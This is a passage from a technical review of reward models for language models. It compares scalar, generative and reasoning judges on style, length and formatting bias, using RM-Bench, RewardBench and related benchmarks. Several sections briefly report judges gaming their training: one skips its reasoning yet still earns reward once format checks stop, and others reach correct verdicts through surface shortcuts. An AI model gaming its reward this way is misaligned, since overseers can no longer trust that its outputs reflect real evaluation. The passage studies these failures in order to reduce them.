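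Most reasoning models still trail the best scalar model on Easy pairs. Wu and colleagues describe scalar and generative models as complementary, with scalar models ahead on easy cases and generative ones on hard cases. That fits most of the table, but BR-RM-Qwen-14B matches INF-ORM on Easy pairs, scoring 92.0% against 91.8%.

Hard accuracy partly reflects skill at finding errors, so it helps to compare models with similar accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match. INF-ORM, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-14B and Gemini all score between 75% and 78% on those pairs. On Hard pairs, their scores range from 44.8% for INF-ORM, the scalar model, to 68.8% for RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-14B. The reasoning model's lead here can't come from better error detection alone.

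The pattern is different for the highest-scoring models, which is easier to see in odds than in percentages. GPT-4o's odds of choosing the correct answer are 3.1 to 1 on Normal pairs and 1.4 to 1 on Hard pairs, a fall by a factor of 2.2. BR-RM-Qwen-14B's odds fall from 7.4 to 3.5, a factor of 2.1. The factor is 2.0 for Nemotron and 3.9 for INF-ORM. By this rough measure, which ignores differences between subject domains, adverse style affects BR-RM about as strongly as it affects GPT-4o or the best scalar model in the table. BR-RM gets more Hard pairs right mainly because it finds more errors to begin with. The RM-R1 models have somewhat smaller factors, 1.8 for the distilled 32B model and 1.6 for RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-14B.

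Four models in these rankings share the Llama 3.1 70B backbone, which removes one difference between them:

| Model on Llama 3.1 70B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 74.7 | 67.8 | 54.1 |
| INF-ORM (scalar) | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 85.6 | 73.7 | 56.5 |
| Self-taught evaluator (reasoning) | 80.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 |

INF-ORM scores 8.3 points higher than the prompted model when styles match and 9.3 points lower when style favours the wrong answer. Its training seems to have taught it both to find errors and to favour long, formatted text. The two generative models improved on Normal pairs by 5.9 and 6.7 points without scoring lower on Hard ones. However, their developers used different training data, so the output format may not be the cause.

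### How the stronger reasoning judges work

RM-R1 is a family of pairwise judges with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Following its prompt, the model first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For reasoning tasks such as maths and code, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its own solution. For chat, it writes criteria suited to the question, weights them, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. Length and formatting count only if the model lists them as criteria.

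The team trained the versions built on Qwen 2.5 in two steps, imitation and then reinforcement learning. For the first step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgements for just under 9,000 preference pairs. About a quarter of the judgements were wrong, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after seeing the correct verdict. The judge then learned to imitate the resulting judgements. In the second step, it received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The DeepSeek-distilled versions skipped the imitation step because their backbones had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples.

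Chen, Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, one a bare list of 11 symptoms and the other an explained list of seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the 11-item list and praised its comprehensiveness. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, criticized some of the 11 items as not typical, and chose the explained list. One of the items it criticized was vision loss, which sickle-cell disease can cause by damaging the retina. RM-R1 therefore reached the preferred verdict partly for a bad reason, which a reward that checks only the verdict can't correct.

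BR-RM, which Jiao and colleagues built on Qwen3 models, judges answers in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes specific problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers using those notes, with instructions to rank correctness above process and process above presentation on factual and technical questions. This is meant to keep the judge from spreading its attention over many minor criteria. On coding tasks, an earlier 32B reasoning model, RRM-32B, devoted about a quarter of its text to whether the code worked. BR-RM devoted more than three quarters to that and computational precision.

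The two-turn design explains only a small part of BR-RM's score, however. A single-turn version averaged 84.5% on RM-Bench at 8B, against 85.0% for the full model, and 85.2% against 85.9% at 14B. When Jiao and colleagues stopped checking the output format, the judge learned to skip much of the reasoning and still earn its reward, yet the 8B version's average fell by only 0.8 points. The newer backbone, the training data and reinforcement learning probably account for most of BR-RM's lead over RM-R1.

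Generating criteria isn't enough by itself to make a reward model resist style. DeepSeek-GRM-27B generates criteria for each question and reasons from them in a single pass, yet it scores 57.0% on Hard pairs and has a larger style gap than GPT-4o.

### Training a judge to separate material from stylistic differences

Two papers from November 2026 address judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge first list the differences between two answers. For each difference, the judge quotes the relevant text from both answers and labels the difference material or immaterial. A material difference affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with an explicit instruction. Length, decorative formatting and filler are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences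 into criteria, compares the answers on each one and gives a verdict, all in one continuous output.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, produced the training examples in separate steps. When writing the criteria, it was given the user's request and the list of differences but not the answers. Hiding the answers makes it harder for the model to pick one first and then write criteria to justify it. The team discarded any example whose verdict disagreed with the original preference label or whose quotations did not appear word for word in the answers. They trained RightDiff on 50,000 of the remaining examples.

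Reinforcement learning came next, on 5,000 pairs that the partly trained judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. For an output $o$ with verdict $\hat{y}$, the reward is

$$R(o)=\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}=y^*]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^*}s_{ij}$$

where $y^*$ is the labelled winner and $K$ is the number of items in a reference list of material differences and criteria. A small separate model pairs each of the judge's claims with at most one reference item, and $s_{ij}$ is the quality of that match, from 0 to 1. The symbol $\sigma^*$ stands for the best such pairing. Only the judge's first $K$ claims count, so listing dozens of differences in the hope of a match earns nothing.

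Suppose the reference list has three items, and two of the judge's first three claims match items with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The judge's reward is then (0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that picks the right answer because it is longer, and makes no claim that matches the list, also gets 0, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would give it 1.

The team tested whether this matters by training the same 8B judge with the verdict-only reward. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, as one would expect if the judge were learning surface shortcuts that work on the easier test. The share of verdicts that were correct but lacked matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, RM-Bench accuracy rose to 76.1% and that share fell to 5.1%. The drop to 5.1% is weaker evidence than the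 accuracy figures, because language models also wrote the reference evidence and the reward trains the judge to match it.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supervises a judge's assessment of each criterion. A judge rewarded only for its verdict can mark its preferred answer as the winner on every criterion, whether or not that is true, without being penalised. The paper's system, STEP-GRM, rewards the judge for agreeing with a separate 4B model that compares the two answers on one criterion at a time without seeing the judge's overall verdict. A set of reference criteria also guides the judge during training but is not available afterwards. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, verdict-only training raised the judge's overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. STEP-GRM reached 76.7%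 overall and 65.8% on criteria.

Neither method sets a new high on RM-Bench. STEP-GRM's 8B version averages 75.7% and RightDiff averages 76.1%, while BR-RM averages 85.0% on an 8B Qwen3 backbone. Both papers leave BR-RM out of their main comparisons, which limits their claims to lead the field. BR-RM was also rewarded only for its verdicts, apart from a format check, so this kind of reward does not always limit a judge's performance. BR-RM may score higher because it had more room to reason. The November papers capped each judgement at 4,096 and 2,048 tokens during training, while BR-RM had 16,384 tokens for the prompt and judgement together. Both November papers' main results break RM-Bench down by subject, not by style condition, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from Hard pairs.

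### Exceptions in both directions

The most important exception is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model trained on 20 million annotations. Wu and colleagues report that it averages 82.6% on RM-Bench, above both November systems and the 14B RM-R1 models, and far above GPT-4o. A 4B version averages 81.6%. If the 8B Skywork model matched BR-RM's 8B version on Easy and Normal pairs, its Hard accuracy would be about 69%, so a scalar model can probably come close to the reasoning models even when style favors the worse answer.

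Scalar models also differ widely from one another. BTRM, a 7B model, had a style gap of 56.2 points in Liu and colleagues' results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has a gap of 23.1 points, compared with 42.4 for the 8B Llama model from the same developer. This 19.3-point difference is as large as many of the differences between scalar and generative models.

Small gaps between Easy and Hard pairs don't always go with long reasoning either. Wu and colleagues' direct-verdict model does slightly better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. EvalPlanner, which plans its evaluation before carrying it out, also does better on Hard pairs and is more accurate than the direct-verdict model. But it scores 81.1% on Easy pairs, compared with 92.0% for BR-RM, and may lean slightly towards plainer answers.

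Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps clearly only above 14 billion parameters, and the average scores of JudgeLRM and the 7B RM-R1 models support this. Results on Hard pairs are more mixed. The DeepSeek-distilled 7B RM-R1 scores 68.1% on them, 12 points above Nemotron, but only 75.9% on Easy pairs. The 8B version of BR-RM scores 76.1% on Hard pairs, so a small model can do well on them with the right backbone and training.

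Combining the two kinds can bring back the gap between Easy and Hard pairs. The Uncertainty-Router, a 2026 system, uses an 8B reward model for most pairs and sends the rest to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 when the small model has high uncertainty. It scores 93.6% on Easy pairs, higher than any model in the main table, but only 65.3% on Hard ones. A likely cause is that style can make the small model confidently wrong, so the router doesn't send those pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

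### What the rankings leave uncontrolled

The models range from 7 billion to 340 billion parameters, but size helps the scalar ones little. The 70B INF-ORM does slightly worse on Hard pairs than the 8B Skywork model. Larger RM-R1 models do better than smaller ones, which Chen, Li and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning judges make better use of a bigger backbone.

Release date is harder to rule out as an explanation. The scalar models in the main table date from 2024, while most of the strong reasoning models appeared in 2025 on newer backbones. The November 2026 papers still use the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rankings don't show how well a current commercial model would judge. GPT-4o also wrote the maths and code errors in RM-Bench, and it may be unusually bad at detecting its own mistakes.

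Training data may matter most. The four implicit models that Liu and colleagues compared with scalar ones differ only in their preference data, yet their Hard accuracies differ by up to 44 points. Chen, Li and colleagues found a flaw in a widely used collection of 80,000 preference pairs released by the Skywork team. In about 30% of the pairs, the rejected answer contained a formatting marker that opens a turn of conversation and the chosen answer never did, so a model could learn to spot the rejected answer by its marker. They removed those pairs before training and included 8,504 pairs aimed at length bias, which other models in the ranking may not have been trained on. Such pairs don't guarantee a small style gap, since the scalar model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, named after the dataset they come from, has a gap of 34.4 points.

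Training data may also overlap with the test questions. Chen, Li and colleagues mark three Skywork models as possibly contaminated on RewardBench. They give no such warning for the RM-Bench scores, but that test's maths and code problems come from collections that were public well before the reasoning judges appeared. A newer backbone's pretraining data may have included the problems and their solutions. That would help most on maths, where the DeepSeek-distilled 32B RM-R1 scores 91.8% against INF-ORM's 65.6%.

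## Does the advantage remain when training data and base model are matched?

A direct-verdict model and a scalar model learn from nearly the same loss. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues show this by working through the verdict-token loss with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct verdict from 100% to $1-\varepsilon$ and gives the remaining $\varepsilon$ to the wrong verdict. The output layer gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the logits into probabilities. Let $d$ be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". If "A" and "B" are the only possible replies, "A" has probability $\sigma(d)$ and "B" has probability $\sigma(-d)$. For a pair whose first answer is better, the loss is

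$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

Because $\log\sigma(-d)=\log\sigma(d)-d$, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(d)+\varepsilon d$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the gap between two logits replacing the gap between two scores. The second is a penalty that grows with the gap. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d)-(1-\varepsilon)$, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct verdict a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that probability is 90% and the gap is $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. The loss there is 0.33, and it rises to 0.51 at a gap of 5. Without smoothing, the slope is always negative, so training keeps widening the gap on every pair, including pairs where annotators chose the longer answer for its length.

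The two designs also compute their gaps in much the same way. The output layer obtains a token's logit by multiplying the last hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by that token's weights, so

$$d=\langle \mathbf{u}_A-\mathbf{u}_B,\;\mathbf{h}\rangle$$

This is the scalar model's formula with $\mathbf{u}_A-\mathbf{u}_B$ as the weights. Those weights start from their pretrained values in a direct-verdict model, whereas a scalar model starts with a new layer. More importantly, $\mathbf{h}$ now encodes an instruction and both answers.

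A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the gaps between its scores must add up. The invented scalar model from the RM-Bench example scores the markdown version of a correct answer 1.4 points above the concise version and 1.0 point above a wrong answer in markdown. It must therefore score the concise correct answer 0.4 points below the wrong markdown answer. A model that reads both answers together has no such constraint. It could use style only to break ties, preferring markdown when two answers make the same claims but still choosing the concise correct answer over the wrong markdown one. However, the loss does not require this, and the lack of constraint also allows the model's verdict to change when the answers swap places.

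### Llama 3.1 8B with and without a written verdict

Mahan and colleagues built all their models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared a scalar model, a direct-verdict model, several reasoning judges and PairRM, which reads both answers together but outputs numbers. They ran the comparison on two training sets, the first of which, UltraFeedback, has 61,000 preference pairs about general instruction following.

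On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the scalar model, PairRM and the direct-verdict model all scored between 73% and 74%, and the best reasoning judge scored 73.9%. The scores differed more on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources. The direct-verdict model scored 78.9%, ahead of both the scalar model and PairRM, and the reasoning judge scored 81.9%. PairRM also reads the two answers side by side, so its lower score suggests that doing so is not enough to produce the direct-verdict model's lead.

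In Mahan and colleagues' tests, the reasoning judge's extra 3 points depended on taking a majority vote over 32 judgements per pair. After the first of three training rounds, it scored 81.3% on RewardBench with voting and 78.3% with a single judgement, which was no better than the direct verdict. A direct-verdict model would gain little from voting, because one pass already gives the probability of each verdict. The reasoning judge's clearest advantage was on safety prompts, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. On the rest of RewardBench, the two generative designs were about equal.

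The second training set, UltraInteract, consists of branching solutions to maths, coding and logic problems. Here the models without reasoning did best in their own domain, at about 94%. The reasoning judge scored 90.2% and the untrained Llama 68.8%. On RewardBench's maths and code pairs the order reversed:

| Model, trained on UltraInteract | RewardBench maths and code pairs |
|---|---|
| Scalar | Below 50% |
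| Direct verdict | 70.8% |
| Untrained Llama, reasoning first | 76.6% |
| Reasoning judge | 87.2% |

The scalar model's below-chance score means that it had learned to favour the wrong answers on these pairs. Answer format may explain this, since the correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench's maths pairs present their final results differently, and a model that preferred the incorrect solutions' format would be consistently wrong. Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The direct-verdict model did not fall below chance, but it still did worse than the untrained Llama did when it reasoned first. On the remaining RewardBench pairs, the untrained judge scored 78.0%, higher than every trained model, and the reasoning judge lost only 3 points.

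Results also depended heavily on how the judge was taught to reason. A judge trained only on its own successful attempts scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, about the same as the untrained Llama. Training it on justifications written by a model that already knew the correct verdict made it match the best judge on UltraFeedback, but it scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5% on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that another model's reasoning differs too much from what the judge would write itself, so its reasoning on unfamiliar prompts strays from what it was trained on. Another judge trained on reasoning from the larger Llama 3.1 70B in the first round and on its own attempts in later rounds, and its RewardBench score fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the three rounds. With the same backbone and preference pairs, reasoning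 judges ranged from 63.4% to 81.9%, a much wider spread than the 3 points between the best of them and the direct verdict.

### GRAM's 11-point lead

In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues compared scalar and direct-verdict models without written reasoning on two Llama backbones. All the models in the table learned from the same collection of preference pairs, Unified-Feedback. For each backbone, the first column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection, and the second gives accuracy on RewardBench.

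| Model | 8B, held-out | 8B, RewardBench | 3B, held-out | 3B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Scalar with an extra text-generation loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Direct verdict | 66.8 | 80.0 | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 83.6 |

The plain scalar model beats the plain direct-verdict model by 2.5 to 3 points on held-out pairs similar to its training data, but loses by about 6 points on RewardBench. Its higher held-out score doesn't necessarily show better judgement, because a model scores well on those pairs by matching the original labels, including any preference for length.

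The paper's headline figure is GRAM's lead of 11.0 points over the plain scalar model at 8B. Only 5.9 of those points come from switching to a verdict token. The other 5.1 come from two additions to training. One is label smoothing. The other is a preliminary stage in which the model learns to write both answers of a pair from the prompt alone, without seeing which one the annotators preferred. Results on the 3B backbone make it possible to separate the two:

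| 3B direct-verdict model | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preliminary stage | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| With the preliminary stage | 82.1 | 83.6 |

Smoothing adds about 1.5 points and the preliminary stage adds about 3.3, each with or without the other. The best amount of smoothing depends on the test. On the 8B backbone, accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at 71.9% with $\varepsilon$ near 0.01, a target of 99% confidence in the correct verdict. RewardBench accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon=0.1$, a 90% target. A model trained to be less certain fits its training pairs slightly less well but does better on unfamiliar ones. The same penalty could also be applied to the gap between two scalar scores, so the gain from smoothing does not come from generating text.

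The scalar model can also improve while still outputting a scalar. Adding a loss that trains the backbone to generate text raised the 8B scalar model to 77.4% on RewardBench, which more than halved the direct-verdict model's lead, and gave it the best held-out accuracy of any 8B model in the comparison. The same change lowered both scores on the 3B backbone. Part of the plain scalar model's deficit at 8B therefore comes from how it was trained, but the added loss does not reliably help across backbones.

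RewardBench doesn't measure the style gap, and its closest approximation is Chat-Hard. If a verdict token mainly protected against attractive wrong answers, its lead over the scalar model should be largest there. At 8B the lead was 5.8 points on Chat-Hard and 7.9 points on ordinary chat pairs. The 3B results fit the idea better, with a lead of 7.2 points on Chat-Hard and only 1.3 on ordinary chat, but the lead on maths and code was larger, at 10.0 points. The advantage on unfamiliar data is consistent across both backbones, but the evidence that it comes from resisting surface cues is inconsistent.

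### HelpSteer3 and human explanations

RM-Bench does appear in a matched comparison from August 2026. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative model from Llama 3.2 3B on the same 40,500 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model did much better on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a test built from difficult questions on which one answer is objectively correct. (The lead mostly vanished when the two models' scores served to train a policy.)

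Both models trained on the same HelpSteer3 preference labels, but only the generative model also trained on the annotators' written explanations of their choices. These explanations can note that a reply is padded or that a shorter one answers the question, which a preference label alone does not record. The ability to learn from explanations is an advantage of generative models for developers who have them, but this comparison does not show whether the lead came from the output format, the reasoning or the additional human input. An overall RM-Bench result also does not show whether the lead came from Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, or from better error detection everywhere.

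HelpSteer3 compares scalar and generative reward models trained on the same preference data but from different base models, so any difference in their scores could come from the base model.

### One model, with and without reasoning

Wu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because their model can judge in two ways. They first trained Qwen3 backbones to give a verdict as the first token, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the same models to reason before deciding. Adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt switches the model to reasoning. They designed it this way to save computing time, but it also allows a comparison in which the weights are identical and the prompt differs by one word. The RM-Bench results are:

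| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, verdict only | 77.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 77.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 85.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 80.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 88.2 | 2.1 |

Even without reasoning, the 8B verdict-only model has almost no style gap. It gains 1.4 points between Normal and Hard pairs, while the scalar model INF-ORM loses 31. Reasoning made the 8B model more accurate in every condition, but it helped most on Easy pairs (10.1 points) and least on Hard ones (5.9). One would expect the opposite if its main benefit were resistance to misleading style.

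Reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by 13.7 points in maths and 10.9 in code, but by only 1.2 in chat and 1.4 in safety. RM-Bench's wrong answers have their greatest length advantage in chat. The improvement seems to come mostly from working through problems, which helps a judge find mistakes in calculations and programs.

Reasoning also made some verdicts worse. On RM-Bench, it corrected the 8B model's first judgement in 12.0% of pairs but overturned a correct one in 4.2%. The benefit of reasoning also depended on the training stages. When Wu and colleagues skipped the verdict stage and trained the 8B model only to reason, it scored 83.4% on RM-Bench and 87.6% on RewardBench, compared with 80.1% and 87.8% for the model trained only to give verdicts. Reasoning alone therefore brought no improvement on RewardBench, and the stronger results in the table needed both stages. At 4B, however,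 skipping the verdict stage made little difference on RM-Bench (85.0% without it, 84.5% with it), though it lowered the score by 14.3 points on JudgeBench, where the model often failed to reach a verdict.

Other models without long reasoning have large style gaps. Skywork-Critic, which uses a Llama backbone, has a gap of 29.1 points. The verdict format therefore may not explain the missing style gap, and three other explanations are at least as plausible.

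The Qwen3 backbone may have had little preference for long, formatted answers to begin with. Wu and colleagues' results include no untrained Qwen3 model, so we can't tell whether training removed a gap or did not create one.

The training pairs may also have helped. Wu and colleagues drew their 20,000 pairs at random from the RM-R1 collection, which excluded pairs with giveaway formatting markers and included several thousand pairs aimed at length bias. A scalar model trained on the same sample might also have had a smaller gap.

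The loss is the least obvious candidate. Wu and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the probabilities of the two verdicts, where GRAM applies it to their logits:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\pi(\text{correct})-\pi(\text{wrong})\big)$$

Wu and colleagues' loss uses the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1 and hardly changes when the model is already very sure. Suppose the backbone gives a 99% probability to a short, correct answer, but the annotators prefer a longer one. With the ordinary loss, that pair pushes the logit gap towards the longer answer almost as hard as any pair can. With Wu and colleagues' loss, the push is about 70 times weaker. The backbone's confident judgements may therefore survive training on biased labels. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and one could apply a similar limit to a scalar model.

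Wu and colleagues did not train a scalar head on their 20,000 pairs. The closest comparison is Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model that uses the same Qwen3 backbones. On RM-Bench it averages 2.3 points more than the verdict-only model at 8B and 3.9 points more at 4B, but it was trained on a thousand times as many annotations. Nobody has shown which type of model does better on these backbones with equal data.

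### What implicit reward models say about verdict tokens

Razin and colleagues did match data, loss and backbone exactly, but for a different pair of designs, scalar and implicit reward models. Their result is easy to misread as evidence against verdict tokens, since both implicit and direct-verdict models use the original output layer. After training on UltraFeedback, average accuracy across the six backbones was as follows:

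| Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Razin and colleagues analyse how one training step changes the score of an unseen answer, in a simplified case where the backbone stays fixed and only the last layer learns. In a scalar model, the score rises if the answer's hidden state resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Hidden states largely capture meaning, so a paraphrase's score tends to rise along with the chosen answer's.

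An implicit model's score depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from its alternatives, which often include synonyms. If the chosen answer contains "film", training can lower the score of the same answer with "movie" instead. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that such a model never does better than chance on pairs of tokens missing from its training data, however long it trains. A scalar model can succeed on the same pairs if its hidden states separate good answers from bad.

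A small experiment showed the effect. The team wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained scalar and implicit models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On the paraphrases, the scalar models remained perfect, while the implicit models scored about 2%, almost always preferring the reply that disagreed. The team also tried scalar models that read the hidden states throughout an answer, and implicit models without a reference model. Neither change explained the difference between the two designs.

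A verdict-token model doesn't score the answer's own tokens. Its gap is a linear function of one hidden state, like a scalar model's score, so there is no obvious way for the synonym problem to affect it. Razin and colleagues' results for the pointwise "Yes" token, which matched their main findings for scalar models, support this.

That removes one reason to distrust verdict tokens but gives no reason to prefer them to a scalar head. If anything, it suggests that the two behave alike when both are given one answer at a time. If so, the advantage in the Llama comparisons may depend on showing the model both answers, on the instruction in the prompt, or on details of training. The study didn't test pairwise "A" or "B" verdicts or written reasoning. Its surface changes affected only wording, so it didn't test for a preference for length either. Scalar models also lost 8.7 points on the paraphrased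 and translated answers.

### The missing experiment

Mahan and colleagues and the GRAM team matched data and backbone but tested on RewardBench, which has no style conditions. The RRC comparison used RM-Bench but gave only one model the annotators' explanations. Wu and colleagues reported accuracy by style but had no scalar model trained on their data. A study that closed these gaps would train five models from one backbone on the same preference pairs:

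| Model | Answers in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One | Number from a new layer |
| Pairwise scalar | Two | Number from a new layer |
| Pointwise verdict | One | Probability of "Yes" |
| Pairwise verdict | Two | Probability of "A" |
| Reasoning judge | Two | Written reasoning, then "A" or "B" |

Comparing the scalar and pairwise scalar models would measure the effect of seeing both answers. Comparing the pairwise scalar model with the pairwise verdict would show whether the pretrained output layer matters, and comparing the pairwise verdict with the reasoning judge would show what reasoning adds. All five designs would need the same form of loss and the same smoothing, or one could win because of a better training recipe. Testing the untrained backbone would also show whether training created a style gap, removed one or left it unchanged.

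Each model would need separate scores on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, and several training runs to measure chance variation. The comparison would also need more than one backbone, because the 3B and 8B Llama models responded so differently to the same changes. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B would make a useful pair, because published judges built on Llama 3.1 often have large style gaps, while Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 judges have almost none.

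The training data should also vary. One set of preference pairs could have the usual excess of long preferred responses, and another could have equal numbers of long and short ones. If all five models had large style gaps after training on the first set and small gaps after training on the second, the choice between scalar and generative models would matter much less than the choice of preference pairs.

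## Which surface cues still sway each kind of model?

Nobody has run that five-model comparison. Several groups have instead tested finished reward models on one cue at a time. Most of those models were scalar, so for some cues the evidence on generative models is limited or missing.

### Length as a preference

Some scalar reward models now mark long answers down. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote many solutions to each problem, and the team kept a correct one (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words). Llama then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution over the wrong one just as often after padding.

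| Scalar model | Accuracy, correct solution unpadded | Accuracy, correct solution padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picks the correct solution when that solution is more than twice as long. The four newer models show the opposite length bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The four include the 8B Skywork model on the Qwen3 backbone, which does so well on RM-Bench.

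When the team deleted from each hidden state the one direction that separates padded solutions from short ones, three of the four newer models recovered about three quarters of their lost accuracy. Those three were mostly penalising length itself, rather than losing track of the longer solutions or reacting to mistakes introduced by the padding. Skywork's Llama model recovered only about a quarter.

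On RewardBench 2, the same four models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between score and length is 0.27 to 0.47 for them and 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures pool all the prompts, and some prompts may lead to both longer answers and higher scores. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation was much weaker, averaging 0.10 in absolute value on everyday requests and 0.08 on GSM8K. The same-prompt figures are more relevant to training, which compares a policy's answers to the same prompt.

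Fein and colleagues tested no generative models, and the nearest evidence for those is indirect. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted words in answers that people or GPT-4 had already judged. Where GPT-4 was the judge, winning answers averaged 325 words and losing ones 239, a ratio of 1.36. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the averages were 192 and 160, a ratio of 1.20. This is only a hint that GPT-4 favours longer answers more than people do, because the two collections contain different answers and the longer answer may often have been the better one.

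### Accuracy on long answers

A reward model can be neutral about length and still judge long answers badly. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-form RewardBench* by hiding errors in long text. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase in one and a true or harmless counterpart in the same place in the other. They made one insertion per thousand tokens, which gives 36 for each instruction and type of error, or 7,200 pairs in all.

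The two copies are almost the same length and differ only in the inserted error, so a preference for long answers can't help or hurt. If the model picks the wrong copy, it has missed the error or given it too little weight.

GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as answers grew longer. It did worst on errors in the middle of an answer, a pattern known from other work on long prompts as "lost in the middle". The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 lost less accuracy with length, and it caught errors near the end of an answer more often than earlier ones.

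Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model learned to attend to the later part of its input because the two sequences in a training pair share a prompt and differ only after it. Scalar models also compute their score from the hidden state at the last token, which may contribute.

This test used one model of each kind, and the two differ in much more than output format. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024, while Skywork's scalar model was trained specifically to rank answers. If GPT-4o read both answers in one prompt, as it did for the benchmark's main results, it had to handle up to 16,000 tokens, while the scalar model handled only up to 8,000. In that case, GPT-4o's decline could come from judging two answers together rather than from generating a verdict.

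In a second experiment from the same paper, the team built 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and fine-tuned scalar and generative models on each group. The scalar models scored about the same on Long-form RewardBench whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to score higher after training on longer answers, and their scores also depended more on the backbone, with Qwen versions well ahead of Llama ones. A generative model is therefore the riskier choice for a developer who has only short preference pairs but whose policy will write long answers.

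### Formatting

To measure formatting preferences, Zhang and colleagues took chatbot replies that contained a given feature, such as bold type, and removed only that feature. Each reward model then compared the two versions. An unbiased model would pick each version about half the time, with ties counting as half a win. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, over 200 pairs per feature.

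| Model | Kind | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Scalar | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 | 28.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Scalar | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 30.5 |
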